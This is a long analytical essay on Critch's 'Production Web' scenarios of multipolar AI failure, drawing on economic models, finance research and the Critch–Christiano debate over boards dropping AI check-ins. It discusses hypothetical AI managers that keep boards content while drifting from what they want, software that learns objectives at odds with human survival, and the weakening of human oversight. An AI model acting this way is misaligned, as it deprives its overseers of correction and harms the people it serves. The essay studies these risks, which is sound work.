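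The argument that bad control is bad business is persuasive for mistakes that lose the company money. If an AI manager ships the wrong goods or insults a major customer, its owners lose money and a rival with better supervision gains. Critch's post also allows for this, citing 2020 policy work in which Hunt pointed to historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle on safety standards, and expected competition to play out differently in different industries. But the market penalizes bad control only to the extent that it costs the company money. The companies in the Production Web are good at their business, and the harm they do never shows up in their accounts.

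A defender of the stories can reply that if markets remove firms slowly, this only delays the ending. If automated firms have an advantage, human-managed firms will lose in forty years instead of five. The reply has force because small advantages add up, as the calculation of market shares showed. But it depends on two conditions, and neither is guaranteed.

One assumption is that the same kind of firm keeps the advantage for the whole period. In Alchian's example, moving the petrol to a different road would strand the travellers who had been lucky and set others moving again. Selection favours whatever is profitable at the time, and over forty years that can change with liability rules, insurance, the price of computing, what customers will accept and much else. A process that takes forty years is easier to redirect than one that takes five because people have more time to make such changes,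 though the extra time helps little if nobody uses it.

The other condition concerns new human-managed firms, which people keep founding. Suppose that every year 5 per cent of human-managed firms close or automate, and new human-managed firms replace 1 per cent of the automated ones. The human-managed share will settle at one sixth, where the flows in the two directions are equal. If both rates are halved, the share still settles at one sixth but takes twice as long to get there, so the reply is right about that case. But if firms close or automate half as often while people found new ones at the old rate, the share settles at about 29 per cent, so slower selection changes the final share. Syverson's industries, with their wide and lasting gaps, look more like a balance of this kind than like a selection process that has yet to finish.

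The survival of some human-managed firms is reassuring to the extent that automated firms depend on them. The Production Web only has to close its production loop, so a sixth or even a third of the economy could stay under human managers without getting in its way. If the automated firms still need human-managed suppliers for something they cannot make themselves, such as specialised chips or spare parts, those suppliers have leverage over them, and the slow pace of selection provides real protection for as long as that dependence lasts.

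## How automated firms raise the pressure on the rest by trading with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how the most automated firms come to deal mainly with each other. A company that keeps its human managers may therefore lose little while its suppliers and customers keep theirs, but far more once they have automated. The automation game does not include this feedback from trading partners.

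### Why a fast firm wants fast partners

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) illustrates this step with an invented steel manufacturer. Its purchasing software asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore at once. Most have sales teams that need hours or days to check stock, consult managers and prepare a quote. A few have software that replies within seconds with a price and a delivery date, and within months the steel company buys only from those few.

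Iron ore is an odd choice for this story. A shipment can take weeks, so getting a quote a day sooner hardly changes when the ore arrives, and most buyers would wait that day for a slightly lower price. Quick quotes matter when the rest of the order is quick too. If a robot workshop can make and deliver a custom part in two hours but needs a day to quote for it, quoting takes up 24 of the 26 hours.

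The value of a firm's speed can therefore depend on how fast its trading partners are. Suppose that a product passes through ten companies, and that each takes a day to agree on its part of the deal if people manage it, but only a minute if software does. When the first company automates, the chain shortens from ten days to about nine, so it can complete about 40 deals a year, one after another, instead of about 36. When the last one automates, the chain shortens from about a day to ten minutes, and the number of deals rises from about 360 a year to more than 50,000.

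However, each of the ten companies saved one day by switching, so a customer who wants one delivery soon gains as much from the first switch as from the tenth. Only a business that benefits from many rounds, such as one that designs a part, tests it and orders a better version, gains more from the last switch than from the first. Critch's precision manufacturers may work this way, but a water company does not.

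A firm can also answer quickly while keeping its human managers, by buying quoting software, setting price limits in the morning and letting the software sell all day. In Grey and Segerie's story, this arrangement doesn't last. Managers try to review the purchasing software's orders, but it places hundreds more while they are reading the first batch. Competitors respond to the market in real time, so the company automates its managers as well. The story is convincing if the orders vary too much for any limits set in advance to cover them. For routine goods such limits would probably be enough, and a board that gives up its check-ins for speed is taking a further step.

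### A threshold model

A small model shows what it would take for this feedback to tip a whole economy. It is an illustration with invented numbers. If a share $x$ of firms has already automated, the net gain to one more firm from doing so is

$$a + bx - c.$$

Here $a$ is what the firm would gain if nobody else had automated, and $c$ is what automating costs it. The feedback is $b$, the extra gain from automating when all other firms have done so, compared with when none has. With $a = 2$, $b = 10$ and $c = 5$, the results are:

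| Share of firms already automated | Net gain from automating |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3 |
| 20% | −1 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 7 |

The tipping point is an automated share of 30 per cent of firms, or $(c - a)/b$. Below that share, a firm loses by automating, and firms that have already automated have a reason to go back. Above it, each firm that automates makes the switch more attractive to the next, until all have automated. A temporary subsidy or a fashion could therefore push an economy past the tipping point, and the economy would not go back when the subsidy ended.

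If $b$ is positive, the pressure to automate amplifies itself, but it can push every firm to automate only if $b$ is larger than $c - a$, which is 3 here. If $b$ were 2, a firm would still lose by automating even when all the others had done so. The value of $b$ is a net effect. Automated partners raise the gain from automating, but automated rivals can lower it, because automating gives a firm less of an advantage over them.

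Better software lowers the tipping point. The engineering assistant in the 2021 stories, which can upgrade the management software, would raise $a$ and lower $c$. If $c$ falls from 5 to 3, the tipping point drops from 30 to 10 per cent, and once $c$ is below 2, a firm gains by automating even if it is the first. Critch and Russell place this invention earlier in their retelling, before the web forms, so the software is already helping to improve itself when firms begin to prefer automated partners. A firm that has fallen behind can also buy the latest version, so self-improvement on its own makes joining cheaper. Staying out becomes more expensive only if the firm's rivals or partners use the improvements.

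Money affects $b$ directly. A currency is more useful to a firm if more of its partners accept it, and a bank that takes a day to clear a payment delays a deal that software can negotiate in a second. If other firms abandon banks, as in version 1a, or move to automated ones, as in version 1c, a company that still pays through a slow bank becomes a slow partner, even if it negotiates quickly.

A single figure for the share of firms that are automated across the whole economy hides clusters, like the one where Critch's web starts. Automated firms might be only 5 per cent of all companies but half of a particular builder's suppliers. The builder would face the pressure of an economy that is half automated, while a hairdresser in the same town would face almost none.

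The model also assumes that automating costs every firm the same, and its tipping point depends on that assumption. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is still 5, but the fifth of firms with costs below 2 automate even if no other firm has. That raises the gain for the rest to 4, so the next fifth automate, and so on until all firms have, without a tipping point. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a tenth of firms automate at first, which raises the gain enough for another twentieth to follow, and the process settles at 20 per cent, twice the initial share.

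Whether the pressure grows depends on the size of $b$, which can't be inferred from rising adoption alone because adoption also rises when software gets cheaper or managers copy each other. A better test would track the suppliers of a large customer that hands its purchasing to software on a known date. If its human-managed suppliers lose no more orders afterwards than its automated ones, and gain no more by automating than similar suppliers with human customers, then $b$ is close to zero in that trade. Firms in Critch's stories would still face pressure from cheaper rivals, but that pressure would not grow as step 3 describes.

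### Speed races in finance

Economists have best measured the reward for being faster than a rival in stock and futures trading. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one moves, the other lags for an instant, and whoever trades first in that gap makes a nearly riskless profit. Between 2005 and 2011 the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each unit traded in a typical gap hardly changed.

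Competition usually reduces a profit, but here it reduced only the time available to earn it, so traders had the same reason to buy faster equipment at the end of the period as at the beginning. This is a real case of rivals' speed raising the speed that a firm needs. A trader who needed 20 milliseconds could catch the typical gap in 2005 but not in 2011.

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the messages that traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including their failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each of the hundred largest stocks. The most common race lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and the races made up about a fifth of all trading. An average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price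 can move, but they estimated the total at around 5 billion dollars a year in the world's stock markets. (These times measure how far apart the rivals' messages arrived, so they do not continue the series from 97 to 7 milliseconds.)

Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the race wins and losses in London. The race didn't drive slower investors out of the market, which fits poorly with the stories. A pension fund that takes a day to decide on a purchase still buys its shares, at a slightly worse price. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. A race can therefore sustain itself for years among a few specialists while everyone else stays slow and survives at a small cost.

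The reward for speed also depends on how an exchange processes orders. Most exchanges process them one at a time as they arrive, so a millionth of a second can decide who gets the trade. Budish and his colleagues proposed "frequent batch auctions", in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clears them together at a single price. Arriving slightly earlier then gives a trader almost no advantage, so traders have to compete on price.

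Many companies already buy this way. They set a closing date and compare all the bids received by then, so a supplier gains nothing by answering on the first day. If automated buyers do the same, $b$ could stay small even when all of them can negotiate in seconds. The protection weakens as deadlines get shorter, because a buyer that accepts bids for only one minute treats all software alike but shuts out a human sales team. Also, an exchange can impose one rule on all its traders, but each company chooses how to buy, and a company that needs a part immediately will not wait for a deadline.

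### How AI buyers treat the first offer

Some AI systems seem to favour speed even when nobody has asked them to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft and Arizona State University, tested this in a simulated market where software represented both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent received a request for certain dishes or building services, with instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. The agent could search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

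The agents chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose building contractors. It took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

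If two offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first, so these percentages alone are not proof that speed mattered more than quality. Another result suggests that taking the first offer does some harm. When the researchers showed the agents a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with a longer list contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer, but they did not test this explanation separately.

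The experiment is weak evidence for a lasting feedback among firms. All the sellers were software, so it does not show what a human-managed seller would lose. The agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases that waiting gets better offers, and newer models may behave differently. A company that overpays because its software accepts the first offer can fix this by making the software wait for three quotes, and competition would reward companies that did so. $b$ will stay large only if speed brings buyers a benefit that remains after they have corrected such mistakes.

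Payment companies are preparing for agents that buy things. Bansal and colleagues mention two Google systems, one that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and one that lets them pay. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, worked on the payment system. Their involvement shows that large companies expect agents to trade, but it doesn't show how much trading agents do now.

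Reported transaction volumes can also mislead. The same person can own the program that pays and the program that receives, and can send one dollar back and forth a thousand times. Developers' tests count as transactions, and so do purchases that a shopper approved with a click. Transaction counts and dollar totals therefore don't show the value of goods and services that separately owned companies buy from each other without a person approving each deal, which is the figure that matters for the Production Web.

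Google's payment system uses cryptographically signed "mandates". A signed digital payment can leave a better record than a bank transfer, which also casts doubt on the lost paper trail in version 1a. Critch and Russell leave the switch to digital currencies out of their retelling and say only that no paper trail is easily accessible and legible to people. That is more plausible, since a company could keep perfect records of a million deals a day and its auditors might still be unable to explain them.

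### What a closed production loop needs

Automated firms can prefer to trade with each other and still depend on everyone else. To become self-sufficient, they must together produce everything they use up. Critch and Russell add freight and logistics to Critch's original list of industries, but the list looks complete mainly because its precision manufacturers can build "almost anything". That would have to include computer chips, the machines that make them, industrial chemicals and spare parts.

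The mathematician John von Neumann published an exact model of an economy like this in 1937, later translated as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. Its processes turn some goods into others, and it puts the whole surplus back into production. Let $z_k$ be the level at which process $k$ runs, and let $\text{In}_{k,i}$ and $\text{Out}_{k,i}$ be the amounts of good $i$ that the process uses and makes when it runs at level 1. The economy can grow by a factor $g$ in each period if, for every good $i$,

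$$\sum_k z_k\,\text{Out}_{k,i} \;\ge\; g \sum_k z_k\,\text{In}_{k,i}.$$

To grow steadily by a factor of $g$, the economy has to make at least $g$ times as much of each good as it used. Its fastest steady growth factor is the largest $g$ that some combination of processes can achieve.

Two industries can grow by supplying only each other. In an example with invented numbers, making 100 tonnes of steel wears out 8 robots, and making one robot takes 8 tonnes of steel. An economy that starts with 80 robots and 800 tonnes of steel can use the robots to make 1,000 tonnes of steel and the steel to make 100 robots. Both stocks grow by 25 per cent without outside supplies, and the industries can do the same again in the next period.

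Now suppose that each robot also needs a chip, and that a human-managed company sells the loop only 90 chips per period. The loop then makes only 90 robots per period, however much steel it has, so the chip supplier can bargain hard even though the loop is almost closed. But chips are small and easy to store. A loop with several years' supply could do without the supplier for that long, and could use the time to learn to make its own chips.

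Manual workers may be harder to replace than managers. In the retelling by Grey and Segerie, management software hires people through gig-work apps and tells them which boxes to carry to which loading dock. Such a company needs no human decisions, but it would stop if the carriers stayed home. An economy can therefore lose its human managers long before its firms can supply one another without human labor, and until then people still earn wages and could strike.

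Von Neumann's model counts the food and shelter that keep workers alive as inputs to production, like fuel, and assumes that nobody consumes anything more. Robots can therefore replace the workers without changing the mathematics. The model also assumes unlimited land and other natural resources. This assumption fails at the end of Critch's stories, when a growing loop has used up the farmland and water that people need.

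### Who buys the output

The steel and robot industries show how a loop could run without the human customers that Scott Alexander thought it would need. If a robot costs as much as 10 tonnes of steel, a steelmaker that wears out 8 robots to produce 100 tonnes has used up the equivalent of 80 tonnes. A robot maker uses 8 tonnes to build a robot worth 10. Both earn a profit of 25 per cent by selling to each other, without selling anything to households, and the profits continue for as long as both keep expanding.

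These profits still belong to somebody. Closure means that production can continue without people, but it doesn't determine who receives the surplus. Each period the loop makes 1,000 tonnes of steel and 100 robots, and it needs only 800 tonnes and 80 robots to repeat what it did. Its owners could take out a fifth of everything it makes and exchange it for whatever they like, and the loop would stop growing but never shrink. This leaves open whether firms that pay out their surplus can survive beside firms that reinvest it.

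*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states have served people largely because they needed them as workers, customers and in other roles. If AI takes over those roles, this reason to serve people weakens, even if no AI system turns against anyone. Critch and Russell make the same point about the web, and compare it to colonies that depended on a home country until they were able to revolt. The comparison shows how a group can lose its reason to cooperate, but a colony that is able to revolt also needs a motive to do so.

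Companies can stop needing human labour while people remain their customers. A retired shareholder does no work for a supermarket, and it still wants her money. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, examines an economy where this is all that remains of the human role. Machines do all the work and all the management, and the aim of production is to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i x_i,$$

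where $x_i$ is the amount of good $i$ left over after production has used what it needs, and $p_i$ is the price at which people buy exactly that amount. Goods such as engines or raw steel that never reach a consumer have a price of zero in this sum.

The paper builds on a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. Each good that stays inside the production system gets a "shadow price", which reflects what it contributes to the things people buy. If people pay 10 for a car that takes 2 tonnes of steel and nothing else, the shadow price of steel is 5 per tonne. McAllester shows that no small change to production can increase the total value of what people buy if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle one could make a profit. Automated firms competing only for profit can therefore satisfy the same condition as a central planner who cares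 only about what people buy.

An economy without human workers need not lose touch with human wants. In the car example, steel has a price because someone wants a car, whereas in von Neumann's economy it has a price because it helps to make more robots and more steel. Firms in the two economies could look identical from outside, since in both they buy from one another and follow prices, but demand ultimately comes from people in the first and from expansion in the second.

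But McAllester stipulates that production aims at what people buy, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will last. McAllester assumes that people have money, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. If people had nothing to spend, every $p_i$ would be zero, and a plan that feeds people would score the same as one that uses up their water. McAllester also leaves open whether an economy that keeps changing would stay on course, since the result describes only a state in which no small change would help.

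Even people with plenty of money might come to matter less to the firms. Suppose automated firms at first make 90 per cent of their sales to people and 10 per cent to one another. If sales to people grow by 3 per cent a year and sales between firms grow by 25 per cent, after about 23 years people will account for only 10 per cent of sales, although they will buy almost twice as much as before. That alone would not hurt them, because a firm has no reason to turn away a customer who pays more than the goods cost, however much it sells to others.

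The danger comes from goods that nobody can make more of. If a factory and a farm need the same river, and the factory's customers are growing by 25 per cent a year, the factory will eventually be able to pay more for the water than the farm can. Food then becomes more expensive even though nobody has decided to stop feeding people. The river's owner grows rich and can still afford to eat, but people who own nothing the firms want cannot. Air is even more exposed because nobody pays for the oxygen they breathe. A loss of oxygen would not lower the sum that McAllester's economy maximises until it affected something people buy.

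## How an AI manager can obey its board while the company stops serving it

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explained how a firm whose AI manager follows the board's orders could keep using up things its directors need to live. The post itself does not explain this. Critch did so after Paul Christiano pressed him to say what decisions such a manager would make.

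### The order to stop checking in

Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that wanted what its board wanted would not sit down with the directors and discuss openly where things were heading. In Critch's reply, it does so at first:

1. The AI chief executive has regular check-ins with the board. It pauses, reports and takes correction before it goes on, so its later decisions fit the directors' wishes better.
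2. The directors come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, because they make the company less competitive.
3. They tell the AI to make more and more of its decisions without a check-in.
4. The AI may warn them that each decision will then fit their wishes less well.
5. They tell it to go ahead, since done is better than perfect.
6. Other boards give the same order. They all wish the others would stop, but neither they nor their AI systems manage to strike a deal that would let everyone slow down.

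Step 6 is a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party would trade away for another available one, but that stands because they reach no binding agreement. Critch conceded in the same thread that his stories would have been clearer if he had used the term in them. (Why boards cannot simply agree is a question about law and regulation, and comes up later.)

Nobody in this sequence lies, and the AI does what the directors tell it to do. It may even have told them what the harm would be. Critch therefore calls it highly aligned with the board. By the time water and farmland run short, the companies have been drifting away from human wishes for years. Each board has approved its own company's part in the drift while wishing that the other boards would not approve theirs.

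Critch also gave a reason why the drift would continue in one direction. Companies can bargain more easily over simple objectives, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. Inside each company, the parts best at making deals grow at the expense of the rest. Competition has selected those parts for speed and simplicity, so they fit human wishes less well than the original company did. But each thing they do is good for the company, given what other companies are doing, so the board sees nothing to object to.

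Christiano asked how the American and Chinese widget industries could cooperate better than the two countries do. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms for free would lose to one that sold it, and its owners would want to sell it anyway. In response to a related point, Critch said that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But their owners would then gain too, so the companies would not be cooperating at their owners' expense.

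### What a check-in costs

The directors' order can be rational. In an example with invented numbers, an AI manager makes 1,000 decisions one after another and then waits a day while the board reviews them.

| Time per decision | 1,000 decisions alone | With one check-in | How many times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 minutes | 2,440 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 seconds | 100 minutes | 1,540 minutes | 15 |
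| 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes | 1,450 minutes | 145 |

The check-in takes a day in every row, and its share of the total time grows only because the rest of the work gets faster. A company that buys software that works ten times as fast but keeps the check-in gets through its work only 1.6 times as fast. If it then drops the check-in, its speed increases by another factor of 15.

Suppose the AI warns that without check-ins each batch of decisions will be worth 10 per cent less to the directors. With six-second decisions, dropping the check-ins would still give them almost 14 times as much value per day, and they would gain even if each batch lost 90 per cent of its value. With one-minute decisions, they would gain only if the loss was below 59 per cent. Faster software therefore makes a sensible board willing to accept worse decisions, even if the directors care as much about quality as before.

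This calculation assumes that the company always has another useful batch of decisions to make. A trading firm might, but a water company with a fixed network of pipes probably doesn't. The calculation also treats a bad decision as a small loss that more business can make up for. If one decision in a million ruins the company, making decisions 15 times as fast ruins it sooner.

The board also has options between stopping for every batch and never stopping. It could hold a check-in after every 10,000 six-second decisions instead of every 1,000. The work would then take 2.4 times as long as without check-ins, as it did with the slower software, and the directors would meet as often as they used to. But they would have to review ten times as many decisions each time. Alternatively, the AI could keep working while the board deliberates. The company would lose no time, but it would make another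 14,400 decisions before the correction arrived.

A third arrangement, in which the AI pauses only before decisions that nobody can undo, looks better than either of these. If one batch in a hundred contains such a decision, and each pause lasts a day, the work takes 14 per cent longer than with no pauses. That is a disadvantage, but Syverson's survey found plants staying in business while rivals got almost twice as much out of the same inputs. Competition could therefore easily end routine check-ins while firms keep the most important ones, as long as the AI reliably recognises an irreversible decision and stops.

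### Alignment as a matter of degree

Single-system alignment means getting one AI system to do what its own principal wants. Christiano tends to ask whether a system is aligned. Critch prefers to ask how aligned it is, because he expects research to raise the degree of alignment without ever making it perfect. He thinks it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, and gives an example. One to the power of a million is still 1, but

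$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

If 0.9999 is the chance that a decision is acceptable, and mistakes are independent, the result is the chance that a million decisions in a row are all acceptable. But a company with this record makes only about 100 bad decisions in a million, and most companies could tolerate 100 bad purchases. The tiny result is alarming only if a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster.

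Critch's story fits better if each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of the company's remaining alignment, because each decision starts where the last one left off. The company then keeps 90 per cent of its original alignment after 1,000 decisions, 37 per cent after 10,000 and practically none after a million. This happens only if the losses all go in the same direction and nobody repairs them.

Even imperfect corrections greatly limit the loss of alignment. If a check-in after every 1,000 decisions restores everything lost since the last one, alignment never falls below 90 per cent. If each check-in restores only half of the shortfall, alignment settles between 83 and 91 per cent, however many decisions follow. The number of decisions between corrections matters much more than the total, which is why the order to stop checking in is so important in Critch's account.

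Check-ins can't repair losses that the directors don't notice. Suppose check-ins fully repair nine tenths of every loss, but no director notices the other tenth. After a million decisions, the company has kept only about 0.005 per cent of its original alignment. This differs slightly from Critch's story, because the company drifts even if competition never forces the board to give up a check-in.

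Critch also considers the possibility that an AI that starts out close enough to what people want will correct itself and move closer. He doubts that the range of starting points from which this would happen is very wide. He also doubts that anyone can say where the AI would settle without knowing its surroundings, such as how hard the other parties are bargaining. Neither he nor Christiano offered evidence in the thread about how wide the range is.

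### Christiano's objection

Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought Critch's AI managers would be very badly aligned, because they know they could do something much better for the people they work for and don't do it. He considered this a standard example of misalignment, in which a system keeps its board content with each decision while drifting further and further from what the board really wants. He would expect the same behaviour if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed the machine learning systems they already had.

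Christiano compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. If you can prevent this only by checking on them every day, so that they can never act quickly for you, they are not on your side. The same is true of a system that behaves well only while you can check and understands that its other actions will lead to your death. Christiano considered these clear cases of what alignment research is meant to prevent, and he thought Critch's story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

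Christiano also objected that competitive pressure explains why an automated firm produces and invests so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. A firm that served its shareholders would use the same robots as other firms in the Production Web, trade with the same partners and produce about as efficiently as possible. At some point the firm in the story must stop handing the proceeds to its owners, and Christiano could not find that point. Companies today produce things as a means to something else. If some part of the web pursues production for its own sake, he argued, then either somebody delegated to a system with the wrong goal or a new kind of agent has emerged from the web as a whole, and Critch describes no such agent.

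Christiano thought Critch could answer in two ways. The AI chief executives might no longer be aligned by then because their aligned predecessors had handed over to systems that weren't, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or they might still be trying to benefit people but lose to rivals that aren't. For the second case, Christiano asked why serving shareholders would cost a firm so much. The answer depends on how much people need to live well compared with what the firm earns.

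Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had already made a simpler version of the objection. She wrote that the management assistants in the stories do not pursue their users' goals, so the stories describe the familiar problem of a single misaligned AI, repeated many times. She did see separate reasons to study settings with many AI systems, because systems that faithfully serve different people might still reach an outcome that is worse for all of those people, as fishing fleets do when they empty a shared sea. Critch replied that this kind of collective failure was the point he was making.

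Kosoy objected to that point too, arguing that companies with AI systems that do what they ask can ask them to work out how to cooperate. In step 6, each board could order its AI to find a deal under which all the companies keep their check-ins. Critch and Christiano agree that an aligned AI is not automatically a successful negotiator. But a system inventive enough to out-negotiate every human manager in business should at least be able to propose such a deal, so the obstacle would have to be getting the parties to accept it and stick to it.

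Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, suggested that the failure to coordinate and the failure to align AI systems both matter. If either became much less severe, he wrote, the story would no longer seem very plausible. Critch agreed, which is a considerable concession because it means that good single-system alignment alone would make the story implausible. Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, thought competitive pressure was the main reason companies would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

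### What an obedient manager would still do

The board has told its AI manager to act without stopping for correction. An obedient AI can still send the directors a one-line message, without interrupting its work, when it expects the company to run down their water supply. The directors also keep the right to ask for a dividend or tell the AI to stop, and an AI that ignored such a request would no longer be obedient.

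So something else has to go wrong. The AI might fail to foresee the harm, although that would be odd for a system so brilliant at everything else. Or it might clearly warn the directors, who receive hundreds of other warnings and cannot tell which ones matter. This seems quite possible, since the board members in the 2021 post are already worried and overwhelmed, but a monopolist's directors could fail to understand in the same way.

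Only one explanation relies on competition alone. The directors read the warning, understand it and carry on, because their company takes a hundredth of the water and the river will run dry whether or not they stop. Every AI manager obeys its board, and every board makes the best choice it can, given what the others do. But the companies also keep paying their shareholders until the end. The shareholders lose the river along with everyone else, though their dividends may let them buy water for longer than their neighbours can. This explanation allows Critch a disaster in which no AI manager disobeys, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question about the missing proceeds.

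The original case is less extreme and more convincing. A board that trades some control for speed agrees to get less of what it wants from each decision, though it would still prefer that nobody made the trade. For the company to end up giving its owners nothing, either the manager must stop following orders or the board must no longer know which orders to give.

### How hard the check-ins are

Another commenter thought the dispute depended on how much work the check-ins take. If one team of people can finish a check-in in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description seems fair. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, the system is badly misaligned, and Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become harder as AI becomes more capable, while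 Critch expects them to stay easy but become too slow for the market.

In the table above, a check-in delays a company by a day but takes hardly any labour, so a rule that made every company accept the same delay would remove the competitive reason for dropping it. The rule would do much less good if the directors learned nothing from their day-long meeting. To test whether they would, one could give a board a set of past decisions, including some that an expert knew to be against its interests, and see how many of those the directors find in a day. If they find most of them, slowing companies down would help. If they find few, extra time alone will not be enough, and companies will need better tools for understanding their AI systems.

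The more hopeful possibility, which the commenter called safety by constant vigilance, was that people would never quite give the AI systems the right goals but would keep them in check through oversight, good institutions and less competitive pressure. The commenter thought the idea deserved investigation, but took Christiano's own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, as a counterexample. In that story, people try this approach and it works for a while, then fails catastrophically.

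### What shareholders want from a company

*How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear[…]*, a comment that opens by quoting Christiano, questions whether companies have that goal even now. Companies are supposed to maximise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, by making customers dependent on it and exploiting them when some of them own its shares, or by destroying a rival whose shares its own investors also hold.

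Whether a company's pollution leaves a shareholder better or worse off depends on how much of the company they own. Suppose a company earns an extra million dollars a year by polluting a town, and the pollution costs each resident 50 dollars. A resident who owns a thousandth of the company gains 1,000 dollars and loses 50, while one who owns a hundred-thousandth gains only 10 dollars and loses the same 50. In either case, an AI manager ordered to maximise the share price would follow its orders perfectly by polluting.

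This is a better answer to Christiano than anything in the original stories, because the instruction was wrong from the start, so the explanation needs no drift or missed meetings. But it works best for modest harms. No shareholding is large enough to make up for its owner's death, so as the harm grows, even the largest shareholders have reason to change the instruction. The gap between share price and shareholder benefit can explain how companies get close to disaster without resistance from their owners, but not why the owners, if they still have control, don't change course when they see the danger.

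### What the firms' software learned to pursue

Critch's case in the comments starts with an AI that follows the board's instructions. The firms in the published stories run on something different.

| | 2021 post | 2023 retelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm loosely pursues | Maximum production in its industry | A mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status |
| How the software came to pursue it | Training that rewarded productive business practices | Imitation of decisions by human business leaders |
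| Form the objective takes | A large, opaque network of parameters | The same |

Neither column includes the board's instructions or the shareholders' welfare. In both texts people eventually realise that the companies have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. The misalignment therefore enters when the new software is trained, years before a board gives up its check-ins. Christiano said that the passage about the opaque parameters seemed to state outright that the firms were misaligned. Critch answered that he would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but he was willing to use Christiano's word.

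The 2023 version by Critch and Russell is easier to believe. It would be strange for a company to buy software that pursues production for its own sake, but many executives want a bigger company and higher standing, sometimes at their shareholders' expense. Software that imitates them could acquire those goals without anyone making a technical mistake. A new selling point of the management assistant is that its profitable recommendations also bring the managers good publicity and useful contacts. So from the beginning it caters to the managers who choose it, who may not be the company's owners.

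But imitation also makes the story's ending less likely. Human executives do not normally use up their own families' drinking water, and software that had learned everything they care about would not either. For the ending to happen, the software would have to learn how executives run a business without learning the limits they take for granted. That is possible, since records of business decisions contain few cases where anyone had to choose between market share and breathable air. Competition among firms is not enough to show that it would happen, because that also depends on how machine learning generalises from examples.

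Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, draws a related distinction between a system that has learned a distorted version of what its overseers wanted and one with an unrelated goal. He thinks misalignment from economic pressure is more likely to produce the distorted kind, which would still care about human welfare alongside other things. If he is right, the firms in the web might leave people a modest share of the world's resources. Martin offers this as a judgement, without data, but it shows that the stories need to explain why objectives copied from human business would give human survival almost no weight.

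The 2021 post contains the same ambiguity. It cites an essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts as an example of how people can sacrifice long-term values through short-sighted use of *aligned* AI. In Grace's example, a businessman called Bob gets a thriving business and the AI gets the future. But in the passage Critch quotes, Grace writes that this outcome required both that Bob misuse the AI and that the AI be misaligned. Bob is content because the AI gives him what he asked for, but the future is lost because the AI also had a different goal.

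The stories as published are therefore a poor test of whether obedient AI would be enough to protect people, because the software in them was never simply obedient. The board's order to skip the check-ins is a fairer test, and it supports the narrower conclusion that competition can lead people to accept less control than they would like.

### Human approval in practice

People may also stop checking because checking has become dull. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), which is about the cost of motivating a person to oversee an AI system as it becomes more reliable.

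An example with invented numbers shows how sharply that cost can rise. A reviewer needs at least 50 dollars to make a careful review worth the effort, and the employer sees only whether the final result is good. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a careful review raises the chance of a good result from 90 to 100 per cent, so the bonus for a good result has to be at least 500 dollars. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus has to be at least 50,000 dollars, and the employer pays it almost every time, even to a reviewer who was careless but lucky.

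The employer can avoid this by planting known errors and paying the reviewer for catching them. That works for invoices and code, where someone can make up a realistic mistake. It is harder for a board, because few people could invent a plausible business strategy that would go wrong in ten years. But the example shows that human review can weaken even in a company with no rivals, since a monopolist with very reliable software would have the same kind of reviewer on the same bonus.

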